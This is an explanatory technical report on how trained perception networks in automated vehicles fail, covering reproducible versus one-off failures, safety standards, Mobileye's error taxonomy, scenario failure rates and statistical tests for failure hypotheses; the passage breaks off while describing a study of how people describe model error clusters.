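# Reproducible and non-reproducible failures in trained perception systems, and when a fix can be guaranteed

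## How trained perception systems fail and how they are changed

A perception system is software that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 30 meters ahead." Cars use perception systems to brake for obstacles, and self-driving cars depend on them for all their driving. Most current perception systems contain neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by training the network on examples instead of writing rules by hand.

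Trained perception systems sometimes miss what is in front of them. Some misses are reproducible, meaning they recur across many variations of the same kind of scene, while others disappear when the scene changes slightly. How engineers can fix a miss, and whether they can guarantee the fix, depends a good deal on which kind it is. Much of the explicit argument about this distinction comes from Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology and so has a commercial interest in the outcome.

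### From pixels to brakes

Most automated vehicles work in three stages, which *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calls perceive, plan and act. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) toward a person standing in the road. The camera produces a frame, a grid of numbers for each pixel's brightness and color. A trained network passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition and produces a list of candidate objects, each with a class, a position and a score between 0 and 1. Further software drops the candidates that score below a threshold and combines the rest with earlier frames and data from other sensors. If the threshold is 0.5, the planning stage receives "pedestrian, 30 meters ahead" when the person scores 0.8, but data showing an empty road when the person scores 0.4.

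Planning turns that statement into an action. For a stationary obstacle, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give the braking that a car needs as

a = v² / (2 · (d − s))

where v is the speed, d the distance to the obstacle and s the gap that the car should leave when it stops. With a gap of 5 meters, the car in the example needs 4.5 m/s², a little over half of what they take as its maximum. The act stage sends that command to the brakes.

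Mobileye treats perception and planning differently because only perception has a clear right answer. Two people will agree on whether a car is in front of them, but they may well disagree on whether to yield to it. Engineers can therefore count perception errors by comparing the system's outputs with what was actually on the road.

### Errors, failures and accidents

An error is a wrong output on a frame. The system may miss an object, report one that does not exist, or give a wrong distance or speed. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) attributes each error to a weakness in the network combined with particular data that triggers it, and stresses that many errors never affect the vehicle. For example, a false alarm in a neighboring lane may have no effect on the vehicle.

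A failure is an error that lasts long enough, or is large enough, to make the vehicle behave wrongly. An accident also requires circumstances in which the wrong behavior does harm.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima quantify the difference. Their model car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s and brakes gently enough to stop 5 meters short of it after 15 seconds. They then interrupt the braking, as a missed detection would. If the interruptions total less than about 1.9 seconds, the car avoids a collision regardless of their timing, because it can brake harder afterwards. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment causes an impact at 6 m/s, as do two interruptions totaling 4 seconds at less critical moments.

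At ten frames per second, this car can safely miss up to 18 of 150 frames. The margin depends heavily on the situation. The car with a pedestrian 30 meters ahead has only about one second before even full braking would be too late.

Sources define failure differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Oboril and colleagues count only collisions as vehicle-level failures, and Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash.

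### What training minimizes

To train a network, engineers collect n examples, each consisting of an input x (a frame, say) and the correct output y. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each wrong or uncertain output. Training searches for parameters θ that make the average penalty small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i. The usual search method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a few examples at a time, computes how a small change in each parameter would alter their loss, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers it. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that a model typically still makes some errors on its own training examples when training ends.

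An average gives little weight to anything rare. Suppose that a scenario, meaning a kind of scene that people can describe in words, makes up a share p of the examples. The average then splits into two parts:

L = (1 − p) · (average loss elsewhere) + p · (average loss on the scenario)

If a scenario makes up a fraction p of the examples and the loss on one example cannot exceed B, the scenario contributes at most p · B to the average loss, even when the network fails on it every time. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a Mobileye paper, gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing traffic. Suppose one example in a million shows such a rider, B is 1 and the average loss is 0.01. Eliminating the failure would lower the average by at most 0.000001, about as much as reducing the loss on everything else by one part in ten thousand.

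The bound needs a qualification because some common loss functions have no maximum and penalize confident mistakes very heavily. The rare scenario then weighs more, but its loss is still multiplied by p in the average. Rarity also limits how often the scenario appears in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) note in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that it appears about p · T times over T single-example steps, so ten million steps would include roughly ten fallen riders.

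### Mean time between failures, and the tail

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next over all situations, or one divided by the failure rate. Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye calculate a human baseline from German highways, where there were 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometers of driving in 2019. At an assumed average speed of 100 km/h, that is one such accident per 130,000 hours. They suggest that automated vehicles should do 10 to 100 times better than people, with an MTBF of a million hours or more.

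To relate this target to perception, they multiply the rate of severe misses by the probability that the car is in a dangerous situation when a miss occurs. That probability is about 20 percent, based on drone recordings of highway traffic. An MTBF of a million hours therefore allows one severe miss per 200,000 hours.

They also ran a lidar-based detector from academic research on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses, which together lasted 17 frames. They count every frame as a separate miss and get an MTBF of 0.4 hours, whereas counting each episode once would give about 2.3 hours. Neither number describes a commercial product, but the difference shows why an MTBF should be quoted with its definition of a failure.

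The multiplication is valid only if misses and dangerous situations occur independently, and reproducible failures can break that independence. If a network regularly misses fallen riders, for example, its misses coincide with dangerous situations.

Such failures also have little effect on MTBF. If a car that otherwise fails once per million hours meets a fallen rider once per ten million hours and hits every one, its MTBF drops only from 1,000,000 to about 909,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that a high MTBF is necessary but not sufficient. They had already argued this in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), on the ground that society also expects drivers to avoid unreasonable risks. But a failure that barely changes the MTBF also causes few of the accidents. The case for urgency therefore has to rest either on a duty not to endanger people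 in a predictable way or on such scenarios being very numerous.

The word "tail" refers to that second possibility, in which very many situations are each rare but together make up a sizable share of the risk. A common mathematical model gives the i-th most frequent situation a probability proportional to i^(−β). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use β = 1.25 as one of their illustrations, without having measured it on roads. With that value, each situation beyond the 10,000th has a probability of about two in a million or less, but together they make up nearly 9 percent of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assert that the tail dominates the safety risk but do not measure its share.

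Tail situations can be ordinary. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes training data as clusters, one from dry days and another from wet days. A damp road can fall in the gap between them.

### The repair cycle

Developers usually respond to a failure by retraining the network on a recording of it. The vehicle saves its sensor data when, for example, a safety driver takes over or a customer's car brakes hard for no reason. A human annotator, or a slower and more accurate program, then marks what the perception system should have reported. Engineers add the labeled clip to the training set and train the network again, either from scratch or, with less computation, by fine-tuning the existing parameters. They run the new network on stored recordings and on test drives, compare it with the old one, and release it if the results look better.

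Stored recordings make this testing affordable. Mobileye tests components such as pedestrian detection offline, using data its customers' cars have recorded over billions of miles.

A programmer who corrects one branch of an ordinary program can often tell which inputs the correction affects. Retraining, however, changes parameters used to process every frame, so a change made to fix one clip can alter the output on unrelated ones. The retraining cycle also does not establish what kind of failure a clip shows. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* criticizes most autonomous driving systems for still treating failures as isolated clips, though this criticism also advertises Mobileye's own tool. Even when the cycle works well, it handles one recorded failure at a time, which is slow if there are many rare kinds of failure.

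### Random failures, systematic failures and insufficient performance

Automotive engineers classified failures before cars used learned perception. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the categories in ISO 26262, its standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

Random hardware failures occur unpredictably during the life of a part and follow a probability distribution. For example, radiation may flip a bit in a memory chip. Engineers cannot predict which chip will be affected, but they can estimate how often this happens across many chips, and they add monitoring or duplicate parts until the estimated rate is low enough.

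Systematic failures have a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures removes them. A division by zero in a program is systematic because every copy of the program contains it and the same conditions trigger it each time. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) classes all software faults as systematic and applies probability targets only to random hardware failures. For software, the standard relies on rigorous development. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the standard requires no explicit estimate of how likely a software failure is.

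Both classes are defined on the assumption that the system would be safe if it worked as intended. But a camera system can run without a fault and still not recognize a pedestrian in heavy rain. ISO wrote a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers systems whose specification or performance is insufficient, and it names machine learning as particularly relevant. A hazard arises when a triggering condition in the scene activates the insufficiency. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes.

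ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Under ISO 21448, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima summarize it, developers must modify the system whenever a check shows too much risk, and they must keep looking for new problems after release. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), which draws on the standard's 2019 version, describes finding a hazard as moving it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it as moving it from area 2 to area 1. The repair cycle is one way to do both.

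A learned network's errors don't fit neatly into either of the two failure classes in ISO 26262, systematic failures and random hardware failures. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so the same pixels yield the same output, apart from small numerical differences between processors. In that respect, its errors look systematic, like those of other software. But engineers can seldom find a faulty line of code to correct, because the network's behavior comes from millions of parameters and the data used to train them. Instead, they describe the network with an error rate, such as one missed pedestrian in a thousand.

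Opinions differ on how much this changes. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that the existing failure analysis still applies, because a fault in a learned component can only raise its error rate, and the resulting failure is a wrong output for some input, as in programmed software. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification* reaches the opposite conclusion and calls for explicit probabilities. ISO concedes that insufficient performance could count as a systematic fault, but holds that it needs its own measures.

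The second and third views fit learned perception better, because the randomness is in the traffic, not the software. A network's error rate changes when it is moved from a dry city to a snowy one, even though its parameters stay the same. Networks with the same overall error rate can also fail in different cases. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may spread its misses across all kinds of scenes, or it may detect almost everyone who is upright and miss nearly everyone who is lying down.

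## What makes a failure reproducible

A failure is reproducible in the strong sense when engineers can describe it and expect to see it again, as when a network misses nearly everyone who is lying down. People also use the word in two weaker senses. Suppose a car's perception system misses a fallen motorcyclist.

In the weakest sense, a failure is reproducible if it recurs when engineers run the stored recording through the same network. Almost every perception error meets this standard, including flukes, because the same pixels yield the same output. Exact replay helps with debugging but doesn't show whether the error will happen again on the road.

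Restaging a failure is a stricter test than replaying the recording. A crew lays a dummy on a test track and drives toward it. The pixels differ from those in the recording, so if the system misses the dummy again, the failure persists under at least some change in input. The amount of change depends on how closely the crew copies the original scene. A close enough copy can reproduce an error that depends on one particular jacket against one particular wall.

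A failure is reproducible in the strongest sense when it recurs across variations of a scene. To test this, engineers change the rider's clothing, the road, the light and the distance, and keep only the features in the description, a rider lying in the road facing traffic. If the network still misses many of these riders, the failure is tied to that kind of scene rather than to one recording.

Repair depends on this last sense of reproducibility. No car will record exactly the same pixels again, and the next fallen rider will look little like the recorded one, even if the same description fits both. A fix is therefore useful only if it works on scenes that engineers did not have when they made it. If a failure recurs across variations, they can collect more examples of it and test the fix on others. Otherwise, they have no wider group of scenes to repair.

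### The scenario failure rate

The strongest sense can be written as a number, the scenario failure rate:

r(s) = E[ fail(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here s is the scenario, and G(s) is a source of variations of it, each with its correct output y. The function "fail" equals 1 when the network fails on a variation and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over variations drawn from G(s). If the network fails on 150 of 200 variations, the estimate of r(s) is 75 percent. A failure is reproducible when r(s) is well above the system's ordinary failure rate. For a system that misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians overall, 75 percent is 750 times the ordinary rate.

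The notation G(s) comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who use it to define a training objective. They want the parameters θ that minimize

max over s of E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

where ℓ is the training loss. The maximum picks out the scenario on which the network does worst, and the average inside it keeps single strange examples from dominating.

They contrast this with boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. In their account, boosting minimizes the largest loss on any single example. If an annotator has marked a pedestrian on an empty stretch of road, that frame can produce the largest loss in the training set, and boosting then pushes the network toward the false label. If the frame is one of 200 variations of a scenario, and its loss is 1 while the others are near 0, it raises the scenario's average loss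 by only 0.005.

Loss can rise without a failure occurring. If the system's threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian's score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises, but the system still reports the pedestrian. The scenario failure rate counts only failures, so it is easier than loss to relate to what the car does.

Researchers outside Mobileye also test by scenario. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) evaluates a driving system on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 short simulated routes covering 17 classes of rare hazard. The paper's stated reason for using Fail2Drive is that more general test suites reward average competence on familiar routes. But Fail2Drive has only about 12 routes per class, so the result on one route changes a class's failure rate by about 8 percentage points.

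### Mobileye's four error types

Mobileye sorts a self-driving system's errors into four types, each with its own remedy. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, presented the four types at the CES trade show in January 2025.

| Error type | What it includes | Mobileye's method |
|---|---|---|
| Planning errors | Misreading other road users' intentions; lapses of judgment | Formal driving rules, which Mobileye calls Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
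| Identifiable errors | A broken sensor or computer; a software bug such as corrupted memory | Detect the fault and stop safely on the shoulder |
| Reproducible errors | The system fails without noticing, and engineers can easily repeat the failure on a test track | Eliminate those that pose an "unreasonable" risk, and disclose where the boundary lies |
| Black swans | Rare, unexpected failures that engineers cannot easily predict or repeat | Redundancy, so that a failure requires at least two subsystems to fail |

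Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* matches identifiable errors to ISO 26262 and reproducible errors to ISO 21448, the standard for systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough.

Mobileye classifies failures by whether the system detects them and, separately, whether engineers can reproduce them. Software can detect a dead camera because it sends no frames, but it can't detect a missed pedestrian, because the planning stage receives the same input as it would for an empty road. Many ordinary software bugs are also easy to reproduce, but Mobileye counts them as identifiable, so its term "reproducible errors" covers only repeatable failures that the system doesn't detect.

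"Black swan" also needs care, because other authors use it differently. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, uses the term for any rare but catastrophic failure. If a car hit every fallen motorcyclist, that failure would be a black swan in this sense, but Mobileye would call it a reproducible error. Mobileye's definition depends only on whether the failure recurs, so a black swan by that definition may be harmless.

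### From the test track to the nameable scenario

Mobileye has changed its criterion for a reproducible error. In 2025, an error was reproducible if engineers could easily repeat it on a test track. In May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wrote that a reproducible error is a scenario that their AI agent, Meteor, "can name." Meteor analyzes failures with a model that handles both images and language.

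A failure can meet one criterion but not the other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list an airplane on the road among their rare scenarios. An agent can easily name this scenario, but few test tracks can stage it. The track criterion also requires only that a failure can be restaged, so the error that depends on one particular jacket and one particular wall can meet it.

Naming a failure scenario fits the strongest sense of reproducibility better, since a name covers many scenes. But a name alone is weak evidence, because a fluent model can probably offer a plausible explanation for almost any clip. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore accept a proposed scenario only if the network's loss on variations of that scenario is significantly higher than the network's average loss. Most of the evidence then comes from this measurement, and the name determines what to measure.

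The naming criterion can also exclude too many failures. A network might fail across many different scenes because of a pattern of texture or contrast that nobody has a word for. Its failure rate on those scenes would be high, but an agent that could not describe them would class each miss as a black swan. If the company improved its agent, some of those black swans would become reproducible errors even though the perception network had not changed. A company that relies on this criterion can also treat any failure its own tool cannot describe as beyond targeted repair. The scenario failure rate avoids part of this problem, because engineers can draw variations from any set of scenes they can specify, by name or otherwise.

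### Repeatable bugs and vanishing bugs

Programmers have long made a similar distinction. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied failures at Tandem Computers, which made machines designed to run without interruption. Gray divided software bugs into Bohrbugs, which return whenever the program repeats the operation, and Heisenbugs, which vanish on a retry. The names refer to Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom and Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

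Gray estimated the proportions from the spooler error logs of several dozen systems. The spooler is a group of processes that each stop on detecting a fault. A partner process then retries the operation, and if the partner fails too, the bug counts as a Bohrbug. Only one of 132 faults met this test. Gray thought this was because testing and months or years of use remove the bugs that always come back. Those that remain tend to depend on unusual timing or on a full disk, conditions that have often changed by the time of the retry.

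The remedies resemble Mobileye's. Programmers find and correct Bohrbugs, and a system can survive Heisenbugs by retrying or switching to a backup. A Bohrbug can be rare. UMass Amherst's *CMPSCI 691ST* course notes define it as a bug that appears consistently under well-defined but possibly unknown conditions, and add that some Bohrbugs sit in parts of a program that rarely run. The fallen motorcyclist is a close analogue because the failure occurs reliably under conditions that are rare.

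The comparison fails in two ways. Gray's retry begins when a process detects its own fault, but a perception system that misses a pedestrian has no signal to trigger a retry. Even if it had one, running the same network again on the same frame would not help. Gray makes the equivalent point that two processors executing one program in lockstep hit the same bug and fail in the same way.

The one-in-132 figure does not apply to perception networks either. Tandem's software had few Bohrbugs left because testing and use had exposed them. A rare scenario seldom appears in a network's training data or test drives, so a failure that occurs every time the scenario arises can remain after both training and testing. Even at Tandem, about a third of the system failures reported over seven months were recurring problems in new products.

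Gray's experiment also retried each operation only once, so a bug that came back on one retry in five would usually have counted as a Heisenbug.

### Hard cases

The fallen motorcyclist is the easy case if the network misses every such rider. The failure recurs on replay, on a test track and across variations, so r(s) is 100 percent. The rarity of such falls affects the total harm the failure causes but not r(s), because G(s) contains only scenes in which a rider has fallen in front of a car.

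Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the opposite case, a single odd frame "that won't survive resampling." Suppose a reflection hides a pedestrian's outline for one frame. Engineers vary the light, the pedestrian and the street, and the network detects 999 people out of 1,000, its usual rate. The failure is therefore non-reproducible, even though the original frame fails on every replay. This conclusion is provisional, because a low failure rate shows only that the failure did not recur across the variations tried, whereas a high rate would show that it does recur. If the real trigger was low sun on wet asphalt and none of the variations had a wet road, the engineers tested the wrong scenario.

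An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misreads it. Some adversarial images fool the network on every replay but stop working if the image shifts by a few pixels or the brightness changes. If G(s) consists of ordinary variations of the scene, almost none of them will contain the pattern the attacker computed, so r(s) will be close to the ordinary rate and the failure is non-reproducible by this definition.

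The image could still be harmful. The scenario could instead be "an attacker computes a new alteration for the current frame and inserts it into the camera's output." The failure rate might then be near 100 percent, because G(s) now includes the attacker. The same would hold for a printed sticker that fooled the network from many angles. Whether an adversarial failure counts as reproducible therefore depends on what the attacker can do when the car encounters the scene.

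A detector's failure rate depends on whether failures are counted per frame or per encounter. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in every other frame. If later software carries each detection forward by one frame, the planning stage receives an unbroken report and the car brakes normally. The failure rate is then 50 percent per frame but zero per encounter. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing failure can only be judged against the design of the whole vehicle. For repair, the encounter is usually the better unit. Neighboring frames are also nearly identical, so 150 frames of one pedestrian contain far fewer than 150 variations.

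Finally, suppose the network fails on 20 percent of a scenario's variations, against an ordinary rate of 0.1 percent. The definition rightly counts this failure as reproducible, because the network fails 200 times as often in this scenario as it does on average. But a crew that restages the scene five times, varying it independently each time, has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and might well conclude that the error is hard to reproduce.

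### Failure across close variants

Intermediate failure rates may be common in capable AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

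The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

These figures give a rough idea of how the errors cluster. If a model fails on 3 percent of single tries, and all of its errors fall within the 14 percent of families it did not get entirely right, then its failure rate inside those families is about 3/14, or roughly 20 percent. The same five models also solved every family at least once, so their remaining weaknesses were mostly partial, closer to the 20 percent scenario than to the rider whom the network always misses.

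The measurement differs from a scenario failure rate in three ways. A language model can give different answers to an identical question, so some of the inconsistency would appear even without variants. Four questions are also too few to estimate the rate for one family. Finally, Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so 3 percent is not a general error rate. Even so, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text.

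### Unreasonable risk

A reproducible failure can be unacceptable even in a system with an excellent mean time between failures. Mobileye's *Autonomous decisions the bias variance tradeoff in self driving technology* gives ten million hours of driving between critical failures as the target in the company's work with carmakers, and uses the example of a fleet of a million cars that each drive one hour a day. At that rate, the fleet would have about 36 critical failures a year. If one of these cars also met a fallen motorcyclist once per hundred million hours of fleet driving, and the system failed every time, that would add between three and four failures a year.

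The added failures are few, but the company can foresee them, unlike the other 36. After two or three, it knows what will happen to the next fallen rider. If it keeps the cars on the road unchanged, it accepts a specific harm to a specific group of people who gain little from the fleet's good average. The duty of care that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua invoke applies here. Mobileye adds that people expect a driver to respond properly to a baby lying on the road, however rare that is. It also points out that drunk and distracted drivers worsen the human average, which makes that average a poor standard for any single situation.

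The company can at least describe the fallen-rider failure and look for more examples, whereas it may have no way to target the other 36 failures if they have no common cause. Having both a warning and a place to start is a large part of why leaving the fallen-rider failure alone looks negligent. Counting only deaths and injuries, however, there is a serious case for working on the other 36 first, and the size of the numbers supports it.

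A reproducible risk is not necessarily unreasonable, though. Mobileye's example of a reasonable risk is two tires going flat at the same moment, which a test crew could arrange repeatedly. The baby case seems to differ because society expects a careful driver to handle it.

The tire example is also an odd guide to perception failures, since a double puncture isn't one. Mobileye elsewhere illustrates reasonable risk with a residential street with parked cars. Drivers there do not crawl along in case a child on a fast electric bike darts out, because society balances safety against traffic flow. Mobileye applies that balance to driving decisions but holds that fewer sensing mistakes are always better, so the balance gives no reason to tolerate a perception failure. A company that wants to call a perception failure reasonable needs another argument, such as the limits of human eyesight or of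 current technology.

aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarizes a 2024 safety paper in which Shashua and four Mobileye colleagues ask the provider to disclose its boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risks and the method behind it. Outsiders can then object to the boundary, but the provider still chooses where to draw it.

### How the scenario is drawn

Whether a failure counts as reproducible can also depend on how the company chooses to describe it. If the scenario includes only the original recording, every failure has a rate of 100 percent, because the test is an exact replay. If the scenario is "driving," the failure rate is the ordinary rate, and no failure is reproducible. Useful descriptions fall between these extremes, and the rate changes with the description.

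Whether a failure seems reproducible can depend on how it is described. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck as a black swan, citing the truck's height, its white color under a bright sky and its position across the road. A test crew could stage "a white truck crosses the road under a bright sky" many times, even though the full list of circumstances sounds unrepeatable. According to the survey, the crash came after 130 million miles of testing, which shows that the combination was rare but not how often the system would have failed when it occurred.

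Even a narrow description of a situation can leave out conditions that affect whether a system fails. Carmakers tested Mobileye's imaging radar with a dummy lying on the road and required detection from more than 130 meters away. The radar detected the dummy at 181 to 214 meters in open space and at 136 to 143 meters near a guard rail, so it passed in both settings. If the requirement had been 150 meters, it would have passed every reported test in the open and failed every one near the rail. The failure rate for "a person lying on the road" would then have depended almost entirely on the share of tests done near a guard rail.

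In general, if a scenario consists of parts s₁, s₂ and so on, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on among the variations, then

r(s) = w₁ · r(s₁) + w₂ · r(s₂) + …

A rate of 20 percent can therefore mean that the network misses a fifth of fallen riders with no visible pattern, or that it misses every rider at night and none by day, and a fifth of the variations are night scenes. In the second case, if engineers generated new variations, half of them at night, the measured rate would rise to 50 percent with no change in the network.

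Splitting a scenario helps when the new boundary reflects a real property of the network, but it misleads when engineers write a description to fit only the variations they already saw fail. Almost any set of failures has something in common. Engineers can guard against this by choosing the description first and then measuring the failure rate on new variations.

No natural threshold separates reproducible failures from the rest. Failure rates can fall anywhere between the ordinary rate and 100 percent, and each rate depends on how the failure is described and where the variations come from. The same network may miss 20 percent of fallen riders overall and every fallen rider at night. Engineers who know only the first figure may spend most of their effort collecting daytime examples that the network already handles.

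## How to test whether a failure is reproducible

To test whether a failure is reproducible, engineers need a description of the scenario, a set of variations that fit it, and a rule for how much failure is too much. Mobileye's agent Meteor automates the whole procedure. In May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua published an example in which a network misses pedestrians when something hides their legs or head.

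### From one missed pedestrian to a scenario

Meteor searches an index of millions of hours of driving recordings. To build the index, a vision-language model writes about 120 words on each clip, scores it for properties such as visibility and rarity, and records categories such as weather and road type. The index also contains embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar images. A search can combine words, scores and visual similarity, for example to find night scenes with a rarity score above 6.

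The test has five steps:

1. Meteor takes a failure and generates a hypothesis about its cause. In the example, the hypothesis is that the network relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together. It therefore ranks people too low when a foreground object, bulky clothing or the edge of the image hides part of them.
2. Meteor turns the hypothesis into search queries. The five in the example are "missing body parts," "partial pedestrian body," "torso visible, no legs," "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person."
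3. It runs the queries, re-ranks the results and keeps the most informative ones. If the recordings contain too few examples, a generative model produces more.
4. It runs the network on these variations.
5. It accepts the hypothesis if the loss on them is significantly worse than the average loss. The variations then become training material.

The generated variations come from Genario, a Mobileye simulator that produces photorealistic synthetic scenes. Genario can recreate a failure at night or in snow, glare or fog, and can change the road layout or move the obstacle. Mobileye illustrates the simulator with a second hypothesis, that the network does not rank small, low obstacles highly enough when they blend into the road, are far away or have unusual shapes.

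The May 2026 posts describe how Mobileye tests a failure, but they don't show how well the test works. They give no failure rates for either example, before or after training. They also don't give the number of hypotheses Meteor rejected or define "significantly worse."

### What to compare the variations with

The average loss is a weak baseline for this test. Most driving is uneventful, so almost any scene with a half-hidden person is likely to be harder than average. To attribute the failure to hidden legs, engineers would need to compare these pedestrians with others whose legs are visible, at the same distance and in the same light. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does badly, uses a similar control by comparing each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance.

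The way Meteor picks variations could also raise the loss. The posts don't define "most informative," but if it means that Meteor favors images the network is unsure about, the selection alone would push the loss above average. A random sample of the matching images would avoid this problem.

The five queries also describe different conditions, and one condition could account for most of the misses, just as night scenes could for fallen riders. If the network has trouble only with draped clothing, the combined rate could still seem to confirm a hypothesis about hidden body parts. Calculating the rate separately for each query would reveal the mistake.

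Search results also contain images that don't fit the description. Suppose the network misses 20 percent of fallen riders and 2 percent of other people, but only 60 percent of the retrieved images show a fallen rider. The measured rate is then

0.6 · 20% + 0.4 · 2% = 12.8%

Engineers can estimate the 60 percent by checking a sample by hand, then use it to calculate the true rate. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) derives a general form of this correction. The simple version assumes that the labeling tool's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, but the paper's experiments show that this is not always true. Darkness and distance can cause errors in both. The half-hidden pedestrians that Meteor's search fails to find may be the ones the network misses most often, in which case the measured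 rate would be too low.

Meteor also starts from failures on the training set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) recommends separate data, because networks usually fit their training examples closely and their remaining mistakes are much less informative about new scenes. If the retrieved variations were also training examples, a low loss on them could hide a real weakness.

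### How many empty hypotheses pass by chance

Even with a fair baseline, some hypotheses will pass by luck. Suppose a network fails on 2 percent of ordinary scenes, and engineers accept a hypothesis if the network fails on at least k of 100 variations. If the hypothesis is empty, meaning that the described condition makes no difference, the chance of accepting it is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(100, j) · 0.02ʲ · 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 100

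For k = 5, this is about 5 percent, and for k = 9 it is about 0.02 percent. The stricter rule also rejects some real but moderate weaknesses:

| Failures required in 100 variations | Empty hypotheses accepted, out of 1,000 | Chance of accepting a scenario with a 6% failure rate | Chance of accepting one with a 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | About 50 | 72% | Over 99% |
| 9 or more | About 0.2 | 15% | Over 99% |

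A system that can test thousands of hypotheses needs something like the second rule. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are real and all of them pass. Under the first rule, about 48 of the 950 empty ones also pass, so nearly half of the accepted scenarios are false. To detect the 6 percent scenario as well, engineers can test more variations. If they require 20 failures in 400 variations, an empty hypothesis passes about 0.02 percent of the time and the 6 percent scenario passes more than 80 percent of the time.

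The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted results that are false. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) contrasts controlling this rate with trying to avoid any false positive. Avoiding any false positive quickly gets harder as the number of tests grows. If twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level all look for effects that don't exist, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive.

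Many corrections for multiple testing require the total number of tests in advance, which a continuously running agent doesn't have. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses α-investing instead. The search starts with a budget for false positives, each test uses part of it, and each accepted hypothesis adds to it.

These calculations assume that the variations are independent. If 100 frames come from 20 clips of five frames each, and all the frames in a clip fail together, one bad clip produces five failures. If each clip has a 2 percent chance of failing, at least five failures will occur by chance about 33 percent of the time.

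### Whether people can describe the failures correctly

Researchers outside Mobileye call a group of inputs a "slice", and they call the search for groups on which a model does badly "slice discovery". Many methods use embeddings to cluster the images a model gets wrong. A person or a captioning model then describes what the images in each cluster have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people describe such clusters correctly. The researchers trained an object detector on everyday photographs and showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images. Some groups came from two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the detector's errors. The students wrote 180 hypotheses about where the detector fails. The researchers then looked for other images that fit each description and found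 enough to test 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

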